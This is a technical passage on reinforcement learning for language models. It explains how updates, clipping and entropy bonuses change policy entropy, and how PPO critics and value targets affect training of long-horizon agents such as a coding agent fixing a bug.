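### How one update changes entropy

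A language model gives every token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)). Raising one token's logit takes probability from all the others in proportion to what they have. Write H for the entropy −Σ p · ln p, which was S in PPO's objective. Its derivative with respect to one logit is

∂H/∂z(a) = −Σ (ln p(b) + 1) · ∂p(b)/∂z(a) = −p(a) · (ln p(a) + H)

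where the sum runs over all tokens b. If an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(a), the total change is

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(a) · (ln p(a) + H) · Δz(a)

Raising a token's logit therefore lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. This means that training narrows the model when it reinforces tokens the model already tends to produce, and broadens it when it reinforces rare ones.

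Suppose the coding agent is choosing among three files to open, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and treat each file as a single token. The entropy is 0.80 nats and the threshold e^(−0.80) is 0.45, so only the first file's probability is above the threshold. If every context has its own logits, a plain policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to p(a) times the advantage. If the agent fixes the bug 50% of the time after opening the first file and 20% of the time after opening either of the others, the advantages are +0.09, −0.21 and −0.21, and entropy falls. If it instead fixes the bug 90% of the time after opening the third file and 20% of the time after opening either of the others, the advantages are −0.07, −0.07 and +0.63, and entropy rises. It rises until the third file becomes the most likely choice, after which further training narrows the policy again.

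### The covariance account

The average of ln p(a) under the policy is −H, so the sum above is a covariance, and ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz). *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the same derivation step by step. Entropy falls whenever training favours, on the whole, tokens that were already likely. A pretrained model's likely tokens are usually its better ones, so training should normally lower entropy.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the covariance and found that it stayed mostly positive throughout training. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gains. The researchers fitted a curve to the relation between entropy and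 the score R on test problems:

R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants chosen to match the data. When entropy runs out, at H = 0, the curve predicts a ceiling of b − a.

Over the relevant range of entropy, this curve is almost a straight line, so the score rises roughly in proportion to the entropy lost. One model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had an average entropy of 0.37 nats before training. From that starting point, the formula predicts that the model will have made 76 per cent of its gain in score when it has lost 73 per cent of its entropy.

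The curve describes runs in which nobody tried to control entropy, and both reward and entropy changed with training time. It therefore doesn't establish that a model must lose entropy to gain reward, or that it must stop improving when it has no entropy left. The same researchers later broke the relation with two methods that kept entropy higher and also scored better.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Both methods look for the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Each token i in a batch gets its own covariance term:

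c(i) = (ln π(i) − batch average of ln π) · (Âᵢ − batch average of Â)

Clip-Cov picks tokens at random among those with a high c(i) and removes their gradients. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original settings, in which c(i) must lie between 1 and 5 and the method removes the gradients of 2 tokens in 10,000. KL-Cov keeps the gradients but penalises KL divergence from the old policy at the tokens with the highest c(i). *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists a fraction of 0.02 per cent and a penalty coefficient of 1. At these settings, each method affects four tokens when an agent writes 20,000.

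With the settings above, Clip-Cov may keep unlikely tokens in failed attempts from becoming even less likely, although these methods are usually described as holding back likely tokens with high advantages. No log-probability exceeds 0, so a token's log-probability can be above the batch average by at most about the average entropy, say 0.37. If two of eight attempts at the bug pass, tokens in the passing attempts have an advantage of 1.73, so their c(i) is at most 0.64, below the cut-off of 1. A token in a failed attempt that had probability 0.01 has a c(i) of about 2.5. In this group, Clip-Cov can therefore pick only unlikely tokens from failed attempts. Keeping them from becoming less likely also preserves entropy, according to the formula for ΔH.

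In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page that documents their code, Cui and colleagues give average scores in per cent on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO, wider upper clip bound | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

With KL-Cov, entropy was more than ten times the level at which GRPO's flattened out. It is striking that interfering with so few tokens produces substantial gains on the larger model.

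Results for Clip-Cov are less encouraging in longer runs. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on up to 400,000 samples. With Clip-Cov, accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose to 79.7 per cent at 300,000 samples and then fell to 77.5, which they attribute to an explosion of entropy. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, it kept rising, from 14.2 to 15.0. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the MATH-500 accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes, recommends Clip-Cov over a global entropy bonus but also reports a run that did well early and later produced drastically shorter responses.

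### Advantage and confidence

The covariance formula with separate logits for every context is an idealisation, because in a real network all contexts share the same weights. Li and colleagues prove a version that does without it. Suppose an update changes the probability of a sampled token k by δp(k), and the other tokens' probabilities change by δp(i) to make up for it. To first order,

ΔH ≈ −δp(k) · [ ln p(k) − Σ w(i) · ln p(i) ], with w(i) = −δp(i)/δp(k)

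The weights w(i) add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the other tokens' log-probabilities. If p(k) is higher than the weighted geometric mean of those tokens' probabilities, the bracket is positive, and entropy moves in the opposite direction to p(k). Under the theorem, a positive advantage then lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. The bracket grows with p(k), so the same change in probability changes entropy more when the model is more confident.

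This covers more realistic models, but the weights depend on the update itself, so one can't check the condition beforehand. The theorem also leaves out the clip and requires a small learning rate. Li and colleagues measured the condition on Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, with an algorithm that learns only from successes, and with one that learns only from failures. On average, the condition held for all three.

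Entropy can collapse under GRPO even though advantages average zero within each group, because the effects of successes and failures on entropy don't cancel. In the measurements, successes lowered entropy by more than failures raised it, which seems to be because the model was consistently more confident in its successful attempts. This fits the covariance account, in which a model narrows because it already gives higher probability to what works.

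The theorem also suggests a direct way to control entropy. Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, discards attempts with positive advantages when entropy is below a target range and attempts with negative advantages when it is above. With GRPO, it raised average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 47 to about 53 per cent. Lowering the target gradually worked better than keeping it constant. A constant target became unstable in long runs because successes eventually outnumbered failures so heavily that few samples were left for the entropy-raising steps.

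### How the clip changes entropy

Clipping can narrow a model, as the reward does. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the lower clip bound raises entropy and the upper bound reduces it.

A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent, so with ε = 0.2 the upper bound mostly affects unlikely tokens in good attempts. Reinforcing these tokens raises entropy, so the upper bound holds entropy down by stopping some of that reinforcement. If the tokens that reach the lower bound in bad attempts are also mostly unlikely, that bound keeps entropy up by stopping training from suppressing them further. Qi and colleagues observed that PPO mostly clipped tokens with probabilities below about 0.15, which fits this explanation.

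To separate the clip from the reward, Park and colleagues consider rewards that are random and independent of what the model wrote. The expected effect of the unclipped update on entropy is then zero, and only the clip is left. Let Q(a) = p(a) · (ln p(a) + H), which is the derivative from earlier with its sign reversed. To first order, the change in entropy is proportional to

P_low · (E[Q] − E[Q | low]) − P_high · (E[Q] − E[Q | high])

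Here P_low is the chance that a token sampled from the current policy has a ratio below the lower bound, and E[Q | low] is the average Q of such tokens. P_high and E[Q | high] are defined the same way for ratios above the upper bound. The lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip lowers it as long as both brackets are positive, meaning the tokens clipped at each bound have a lower average Q than tokens overall.

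This is not true of every distribution, and the first version of the paper notes that one can construct counterexamples. For example, suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to one file and 0.05 to each of ten others, and training raises the first to 0.61. Its ratio is then 1.22, so the upper bound stops further reinforcement of the most likely option and keeps entropy from falling further. Another exception is a model with random weights, whose distribution is nearly uniform. When Park and colleagues trained one with random rewards, its entropy varied by only about 0.00005 nats over 30 passes through the data.

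They prove the result for distributions with a "heavy head", meaning that one token has almost all the probability. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the usual bounds of 0.2 and small steps, that token needs a probability of about 0.987. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had at least 0.99 at 63 per cent of positions before training and at 86 per cent after 360 steps. The condition is therefore common, but these positions have almost no entropy to lose. The theorem doesn't cover a real choice between two files, so the evidence for such choices is experimental.

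The random-reward experiments used grade-school mathematics questions and assigned each reward by coin flip. With both clip bounds at 0.2, the upper clip's effect outweighed the lower clip's, and entropy fell. Entropy also fell in a Llama model, and in an OLMo model with bounds of 0.1, so the effect is not specific to the Qwen family. A model can therefore become narrower and look more certain without learning anything from the reward.

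Park and colleagues also tested real updates with the AdamW optimiser and true rewards. They copied the complete training state after a first update, then made the second update from each copy with neither clip, one of them, or both. On average, the lower clip alone raised entropy by 0.00054 nats and the upper clip alone lowered it by 0.00157 nats. Only the clipping differed between the copies, so this is good evidence that the mechanism still operates with shared weights and a practical optimiser.

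Training on true rewards itself also lowers entropy. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing the upper clip raised entropy compared with ordinary clipping, and removing the lower clip reduced it. But with no upper clip and ε_low = 0.2, entropy still fell over the run, whereas it had risen under random rewards. Park and colleagues then tightened the lower bound to ε_low = 0.15, still with no upper clip, and entropy neither collapsed nor exploded.

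They compared pass@8, the share of problems solved by at least one of eight answers, with mean@8, the average accuracy of a single answer. With symmetric bounds of 0.2, pass@8 declined during training. The higher-entropy settings prevented this decline, with about the same mean@8. A later experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and three training runs per setting showed a similar pattern. With no upper clip, pass@32 averaged 58.5 per cent across four benchmarks, against 53.5 with symmetric bounds, while mean@32 hardly differed (38.2 against 38.0). However, results were less consistent without the upper clip, and on MATH-500 the standard deviation of pass@32 across the three runs was 11.3 points, against 1.2 with the clip.

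All of these runs trained on single answers to mathematics problems and made 16 policy updates per batch, so clipping could take effect many times.

### An entropy bonus over 150,000 tokens

PPO's entropy bonus, c₂ · H, lowers the logits of tokens whose probability is above e^(−H) and raises the others, whether or not they are useful. On its own, it would make the distribution uniform.

Entropy is highest when every action is equally likely. In an Atari game with 18 actions, that maximum is 2.9 nats. Each joystick position then has a 5.6 per cent chance, and an unusual action occasionally leads to a good outcome. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the maximum is 11.9 nats. Because so many of those tokens are useless, giving them a little probability raises the bonus considerably.

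The third column gives the chance that the earlier 500-token code edit succeeds, which is (1 − slip chance)⁵⁰⁰, where a slip means sampling a wrong token. This assumes that only one token is right at each position, that the model spreads a small probability evenly over the remaining 150,000 or so, that any slip makes the edit fail, and that slips are independent.

| Slip chance per token | Entropy per token (nats) | Edits that survive | Success rate below which the bonus outweighs the loss |
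|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 95% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 61% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 0.175 | 0.7% | 18% |

A rise of 0.02 nats would hardly show on a chart of training entropy, yet it spoils 39 per cent of the edits. The last column compares the bonus with the lost reward, with a coefficient of 0.002 and no rescaling of the advantages. PPO averages both terms over the same tokens, so we can compare the expected reward for the whole edit with 0.002 times its total entropy. At a slip chance of 0.1 per cent, the total entropy is 9.9 nats and the bonus is about 0.02. If the agent would otherwise fix the bug every time, losing 39 per cent of its successes lowers the expected reward by far more than that. If it would fix the bug one time in fifty, the loss is only 0.008, so the slips raise the objective.

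This is a worst case, because a slip in a comment is harmless and an agent whose edit fails can read the error and try again. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives the reward more weight relative to the bonus on tasks with rare successes and lowers the break-even point. But a single even choice between two promising files adds only 0.69 nats of entropy, while a 1 per cent chance of a slip throughout the edit adds 88. The bonus therefore rewards the slips more than a hundred times as much as the exploration it was meant to encourage.

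### When every advantage is zero

On tasks the agent never solves, the entropy bonus is the only term that still changes the policy directly, apart from a KL penalty if there is one. GRPO's advantages are all zero on these tasks, and so are PPO's if its critic has learned to predict 0 everywhere. The clipped term and its gradient are then zero whatever the ratio, though the value loss can still train the critic.

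Without a penalty, the bonus keeps flattening the distribution for as long as this lasts. With a penalty of strength β that pulls towards a reference model, the two forces balance. At any one context, the distribution that maximises c₂ · H − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^( β / (β + c₂) )

This is the reference model sampled at a temperature of 1 + c₂/β, where a higher temperature means more random output. With c₂ = 0.002 and β = 0.001, the temperature is 3, at which a language model produces mostly gibberish. A real batch normally contains some tasks with useful advantages, which counteract this effect. But a small coefficient offers only limited protection, because AdamW rescales gradients by their recent size, so a weak gradient that persists alone can still cause large steps.

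Methods that act through the advantages have the opposite weakness, because they have no effect when all attempts earn the same reward. In the Clip-Cov run that collapsed in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, nearly all attempts failed, so most updates contained no differences in reward and the covariance mask had nothing to select. The model's answers ran up to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. An entropy bonus would have kept changing the model, but without a reward signal to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

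### Shen's explanation and remedy

In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) examines why entropy bonuses work for robots and games but do so little for language models. For a softmax policy, the size of the reward's gradient is at most twice the total entropy of a response, so a policy with no entropy stops learning even if it performs badly.

With an entropy bonus of strength λ, Shen bounds how far a policy that has nearly stopped changing can fall short of the best one. Part of the bound shrinks as training converges. The rest is a bias that doesn't:

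λ · ( T · ln |A| − ln |A*| )

where T is the length of the response in tokens, |A| is the size of the vocabulary and |A*| is the number of optimal responses. The bias grows when responses are long, the vocabulary is large and good answers are scarce.

For the 500-token edit with a single right answer and λ = 0.002, this comes to 11.9. The reward can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. An upper limit on the damage also can't prove that a bonus does any. Going from 18 actions to 150,000 only multiplies ln |A| by four, so the scarcity of right answers is probably a bigger difference from games than the size of the vocabulary. A game usually has a vast number of equally good button sequences, which makes ln |A*| large and cancels much of the first term.

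Shen's synthetic test supports this. It has 100,000 actions, of which between 1 and 15 are optimal. The ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

The proposed remedy, AEnt, changes the bonus in two ways. It computes entropy only over the more probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, so it doesn't reward spreading probability to the least probable tokens. It also adjusts the bonus coefficient during training, raising it when this "clamped" entropy falls below a lower limit and reducing it when the entropy exceeds an upper limit. In the first experiment, the limits were 0.15 and 0.24 nats.

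Shen trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. For the first model, average accuracy was 45.0 per cent with GRPO, 45.2 with an ordinary entropy bonus and 46.8 with AEnt. For the second, it was 61.6, 62.5 and 64.4. These gains are small, and Shen picked each method's checkpoint by its average test score, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. AEnt reached GRPO's best score sooner, after 35 GPU-hours instead of 57 for the first model.

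It is also unclear whether the clamp explains the improvement. AEnt left out the bottom third of tokens for the first model and the bottom quarter for the second. If these are shares of the vocabulary, as the definition suggests, removing a third leaves 100,000 of 150,000 tokens and lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. A much larger cut would seem to fit the theory better. The adaptive coefficient isn't clearly responsible either, since a constant one gave similar scores in Shen's own comparison, though with longer responses and a burst of entropy midway through training.

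There is stronger evidence that the ordinary entropy bonus is weak than that the remedy works. Li and colleagues found that adding a bonus to GRPO changed average accuracy from 47.2 to 47.0 per cent, and adding one to a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses changed it from 47.4 to 47.5 per cent. Shen cites Cui and colleagues' finding that changing the size of the bonus did not change accuracy. The developers of the coding agent DeepSWE dropped the bonus.

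### Token entropy and different strategies

To explore, an agent needs several different ways of attacking a bug. Token entropy measures this poorly because it counts every kind of variation equally. An agent can have high entropy but only one strategy if it always patches the same function and words its reasoning differently each time. If it instead chooses evenly between two files and is certain of everything else, it has two strategies but a total entropy of 0.69 nats. Averaged over 20,000 tokens, that is 0.00003 nats per token, which looks like complete collapse on a chart.

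The experimental evidence is mixed in a way that fits this distinction. Park and colleagues trained one model with one method and 15 combinations of clip bounds. Runs with more entropy solved a wider range of problems, as measured by pass@32, but there was no clear correlation between entropy and the accuracy of a single answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares different methods, and their ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by performance. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0 per cent on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model. *What Broke & Why* describes low-entropy runs in which the narrowing was productive, and a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up while accuracy rose and fell repeatedly.

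For an agent with a sparse reward, the difference affects whether it can learn at all. Suppose eight attempts patch the same wrong function in eight different wordings. All fail, so every advantage is zero, and an entropy bonus encourages still more variety in the wording. If the eight attempts instead spread over three files and one passes, GRPO gives the tokens in that attempt an advantage of 2.65, even though this second group may well have lower token entropy than the first.

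## The value function when the reward comes last: theory and tests

In a successful bug fix, GRPO gives a useless turn as much credit as the turn that found the fault. PPO's critic could distinguish them by estimating how the chance of success changed after each turn, but it has to learn this from a single reward that arrives after 20,000 tokens.

### Training the critic

PPO code usually builds the target for the critic's squared error from the advantage estimate:

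V_target(sₜ) = Âₜ + V_old(sₜ)

where V_old is the critic before the update. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, this target is simply the final reward R, so every token in a successful bug fix gets the target 1 and every token in a failed one gets 0. That looks crude, but the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average of the targets. If 30 per cent of the attempts that pass through a state succeed, the best prediction there is 0.3. Long contexts almost never repeat exactly, though, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones.

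With λ below 1, the target mixes the reward with the critic's own later predictions. For an attempt of T tokens,

V_target(sₜ) = (1 − λ) · [ V_old(sₜ₊₁) + λ · V_old(sₜ₊₂) + … ] + λ^(T−t) · R

Targets with λ < 1 include the critic's own earlier predictions, which makes them less noisy but can preserve the critic's mistakes. They also distort explained variance, the usual check on a critic. Explained variance is 1 − Var(target − V) / Var(target), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a constant prediction. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a critic on targets with λ = 0.99. Its explained variance quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable, because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier output. The policy improved faster and more steadily when they trained the critic on the final reward instead.

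Some trainers also clip the value loss. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, use

L_V = ½ · max( (V − R)² , (V_clip − R)² )

where V_clip is V limited to the interval from V_old − ε_v to V_old + ε_v. Suppose the critic predicted 0.3, the bug fix succeeded and ε_v is 0.2. Once the prediction has passed 0.5, the second term is the larger one and no longer depends on V, so this token stops pulling the prediction upwards. If updates for other tokens have instead lowered the prediction to 0.05, the first term is larger and the gradient remains. Like the policy clip, the value clip does nothing on the first update on a batch. Its strictness also depends on the reward scale: 0.2 is a fifth of the range from 0 to 1 but only a tenth of the range from −1 to 1.

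The clip limits harmful jumps in the critic's predictions, but it also slows the correction of bad ones, and a new critic can start out very bad. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, uses ε_v = 0.2 and a critic as large as the policy. In exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance was −39 when the critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's. The variance of the critic's errors was 40 times that of the target, so predicting a constant would have been far better. When the critic's learning rate was 20 times the policy's, explained variance rose to 0.11, which is still low.

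### How critic errors reach the policy

Let e(s) be the critic's error, meaning its prediction minus the policy's true chance of success from state s. With γ = 1, substituting it into the GAE formula gives

error in Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) · [ e(sₜ₊₁) + λ · e(sₜ₊₂) + λ² · e(sₜ₊₃) + … ]

The first term is the same whichever token the agent picks at step t, so it adds noise to the policy gradient but no bias. The second term, in brackets, depends on what the agent writes. At λ = 0.95 it is a weighted average of the critic's errors over roughly the next 20 tokens, so if the critic overrates confident-sounding text, training favours tokens that lead to such text. At λ = 1 the second term vanishes.

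A low λ also weakens the link between a token's advantage and the final reward. The last prediction error, which contains that reward, has weight λᵏ in the advantage of a token k places earlier. At λ = 0.95, the weight falls to one half over 13.5 tokens, 0.006 over 100 and about 7 × 10⁻¹² over 500, the length of a single turn in the bug fix.

This decay does no harm if the critic is correct. Each δ then equals, on average, the advantage of its token, and the predictions already contain the information about the distant test result. The token that completes the command to open the faulty file gets its credit at once, even if the tests run 15,000 tokens later.

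Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 everywhere. Every δ is then zero except the last, which is +0.7 or −0.3, and only about the last hundred tokens get a meaningful training signal from it. In a coding agent, those tokens may be a closing summary of the fix. A critic trained with λ = 0.95 is also slow to correct its predictions, because its targets carry the reward back only about 20 tokens at a time. If it had to learn each position separately, covering 20,000 tokens would take roughly a thousand rounds of updates. Real critics generalise between positions, so they need fewer.

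### VC-PPO: a critic biased by position

Plain PPO failed badly when researchers first applied it to long chains of reasoning. When Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, its answers became shorter and its accuracy fell soon after training began. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it was unlikely to favour brevity. The researchers blamed using λ = 0.95 and starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, both practices carried over from training on human preferences.

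A reward model learns to score an answer at its final token. It tends to score unfinished answers lower, especially at early tokens, where more of the answer is missing. Used as a critic, it therefore predicts values that rise along the answer even when the chance of success stays the same. Each rise produces a positive δ, and Yuan and colleagues found that the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages. They argue that this led the policy to favour early tokens and write shorter answers.

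The last step of this argument is the least clear, since a preference for early positions doesn't obviously reward stopping. A plausible link is that an answer that stops early gets its reward where the biased critic predicts little, so the reward is higher than expected. Stronger evidence for the diagnosis is that answers no longer collapsed in length after the researchers trained the critic first.

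Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) changes PPO in two ways. Before any policy update, a fixed copy of the policy generates answers and the critic learns to predict their final rewards. During training, the critic's targets use λ = 1, while the policy's advantages still use a lower λ. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME problems was 5.6 per cent for PPO, 35.8 for GRPO and 41.9 for VC-PPO. With up to 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8 per cent and GRPO 38.9, but the two were level on science questions and competition programming.

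Pretraining the critic for longer was not always better. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, they also varied the policy's λ:

| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
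| 1 | 29.4 |

The version of VC-PPO without separate λ values also scored 29.4, and it matches the last row on two of the three other measures. It apparently used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the ablation shows that the policy benefits from a λ below 1, but it doesn't show what happens when the critic keeps λ = 0.95. The table also has no row in which only critic pretraining is removed.

With λ at 0.95, the reward has almost no direct influence on tokens before the last hundred, so the pretrained critic must have provided useful information about the rest of the answer to produce the good result. But Yuan and colleagues go too far in arguing that any critic can be plugged in without biasing the policy gradient. Their derivation removes the prediction at the current token, V(sₜ), but the later predictions stay in the advantage whenever λ is below 1.

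### VAPO: adapting λ to length

A fixed λ treats a 200-token answer and a 20,000-token one very differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same company, ByteDance, set the policy's λ according to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

The weights 1, λ, λ², … then add up to about αl, so the advantage looks ahead over a constant share of the answer. VAPO kept both parts of VC-PPO and added several other changes. The researchers removed each of the seven changes in turn, again using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

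| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adapted λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the wider upper clip bound | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without an extra loss on correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated attempts at each problem | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

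This is the missing test of critic pretraining, which makes the largest difference by far. The seven drops in score add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the effects of the changes clearly depend on one another. The full method scored 60 to 61 in three repeated runs. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each of the three smallest effects amounts to about two problems.

Later researchers kept the formula but chose much larger values of α. For an attempt of 20,000 tokens, the settings work out as follows:

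| Setting | λ | Distance at which the last error has half its weight | Its weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 0.95 | 13.5 tokens | practically 0 |
| Yue and colleagues, α = 0.05 | 0.999 | 693 tokens | 0.000000002 |
| Qi and colleagues, α = 0.4 | 0.999875 | 5,545 tokens | 0.08 |
| Shen and colleagues, α = 1.5 | 0.99997 | longer than the attempt | 0.51 |

Even with VAPO's original setting, the first turns of the bug fix depend almost entirely on the critic. The larger values let the test result influence those turns directly, but they add noise.

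VAPO has not done as well in other groups' tests. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with PPO on mathematics problems. With a 4-billion-parameter model, VAPO scored 32.0 per cent and PPO 34.6; with an 8-billion-parameter model, VAPO scored 37.6 and PPO 37.5. The PPO baseline already used λ = 1, which avoids the decay that VAPO was designed to reduce. Qi and colleagues tested a baseline with separate λ values and a length-adapted λ. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it stopped improving on AIME 2025 after 100 steps. Critic pretraining and λ = 1 for the critic look well founded, but the rest of the recipe may be specific to the original setting.

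### How accurate critics are

One can measure a critic's accuracy by stopping partway through an answer, letting the policy finish it many times and counting the successes. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this with 256 continuations per point for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At best, about 65 per cent of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps, the critic picked the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training. Yet explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks. A critic can score well on that measure by predicting which problems are easy, even if it cannot tell good steps from bad ones.

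VinePPO replaces the critic with the average return of nine new continuations sampled from each reasoning step. Each iteration took longer than in PPO, but the method matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model. Better value estimates can therefore reduce total training time. For a coding agent, though, sampling continuations from turn 20 requires restoring the repository and any running processes as well as the text.

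Ordinary critics still performed poorly in 2026. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested value estimates at about 5,000 intermediate states from mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The critic's mean absolute error on unseen data was 0.161, against 0.164 for the average reward of 40 attempts at the same problem. The critic had essentially learned the group average that GRPO computes without a critic. Part of both errors is noise in the reference values, which came from only 20 continuations each. But averaging the rewards of attempts that had produced the same numbers so far reduced the error to 0.136, so the data contained information that the critic's estimates didn't capture. This method didn't help on science questions.

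Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic's predictions rise and fall with the true value. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and estimated the true value at nine points in each answer. Between neighbouring points, the critic's predictions moved in the right direction 50.3 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 per cent at the last. In one answer, a false claim lowered the chance of success by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

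A possible explanation comes from Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, who call the problem "value flattening". When every token in an answer has the same target R, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

(1/T) · Σ (V(sₜ) − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σ (V(sₜ) − V̄)²

Here V̄ is the critic's average prediction over the answer. The second part is the variance of its predictions, so for any single answer, constant predictions give a lower loss than varying ones with the same average. Neighbouring tokens also share almost all of their context and produce similar gradients, which tends to move their predictions together. With enough data, the best solution would still be the true value at every token, because different continuations from the same point have different outcomes. The flattening therefore comes from learning from limited data rather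 than from the squared-error objective itself.

Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss at only three positions, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through an answer, plus one near the end of long answers. Compared with supervising every token, this raised average mathematics accuracy from 37.6 to 45.6 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one. Using three random positions with the smaller model gave 36.6 per cent, slightly worse than supervising every token. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because random positions also restrict the variance penalty to three predictions and are usually hundreds of tokens apart.

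A larger critic may not be more accurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten random seeds per size. The error was similar at every size and varied sharply between seeds. They suggest that judging a partial solution takes more sequential computation than one pass through a network allows. Their alternative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It was more accurate and improved with size, but it has to generate text for every segment it scores.

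### Repairing the critic

Repairs that need less compute change the critic's output or its training data. An ordinary critic can predict any number, including an impossible success rate of 1.3. Qi and colleagues pass its output through an arctangent to keep it within the reward range. On the 1,460 solvable problems from the DPPO tests, this made training stable at λ = 0.99. They also give the critic information that the policy doesn't receive, such as the correct answer, which sped up learning on a set of 40,300 problems. In the bug-fix example, this information could be the hidden tests.

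Wang and colleagues keep predictions in range in a different way. By Bayes' rule, each token changes the log-odds of success by

ln( P(token | success) / P(token | failure) )

so their critic outputs one increment per token, adds up the increments and converts the total into a probability. Average mathematics accuracy rose from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 73.1 per cent with the new critic and 57.6 with ordinary PPO, which had made the model worse than before training.

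Better tracking of individual steps may not be the main reason the new critic helps. In a separate test with a fixed policy, it got the direction of change right only 52.7 per cent of the time, against 50.7 for an ordinary critic with the same loss. During training, advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often, but much of that improvement probably comes from ruling out impossible predictions. At λ = 1 the advantage is R − V(sₜ), so with rewards of 0 and 1 it is positive in every success and negative in every failure as long as V stays between 0 and 1. A bounded critic without the running total also beat ordinary PPO, though by less.

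The choice of training data matters particularly for agents, which often run out of turns or context. Many trainers leave unfinished attempts out of policy updates because their rewards are noisy. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving them out of the critic's training too makes the policy maximise the reward among finished attempts only. An agent that finishes 10 per cent of its bug fixes and passes 90 per cent of those would then score higher than one that finishes 80 per cent and passes 70 per cent of those. In the paper's programming runs with a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of unfinished attempts approached 100 per cent when both the policy's and the critic's data were filtered, and filtering only the policy's data worked better.

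They also give less weight to tasks whose rewards vary widely between attempts, which would otherwise dominate the critic's updates. With both changes and smaller critic batches, the best scores were higher than PPO's by a relative 15 per cent on programming, 2 per cent on mathematics and 9 per cent on multi-turn search, the closest of the three to an agent's work. Each comparison has only one run per method, so the stability of that run is encouraging but not conclusive.

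### When almost every attempt fails

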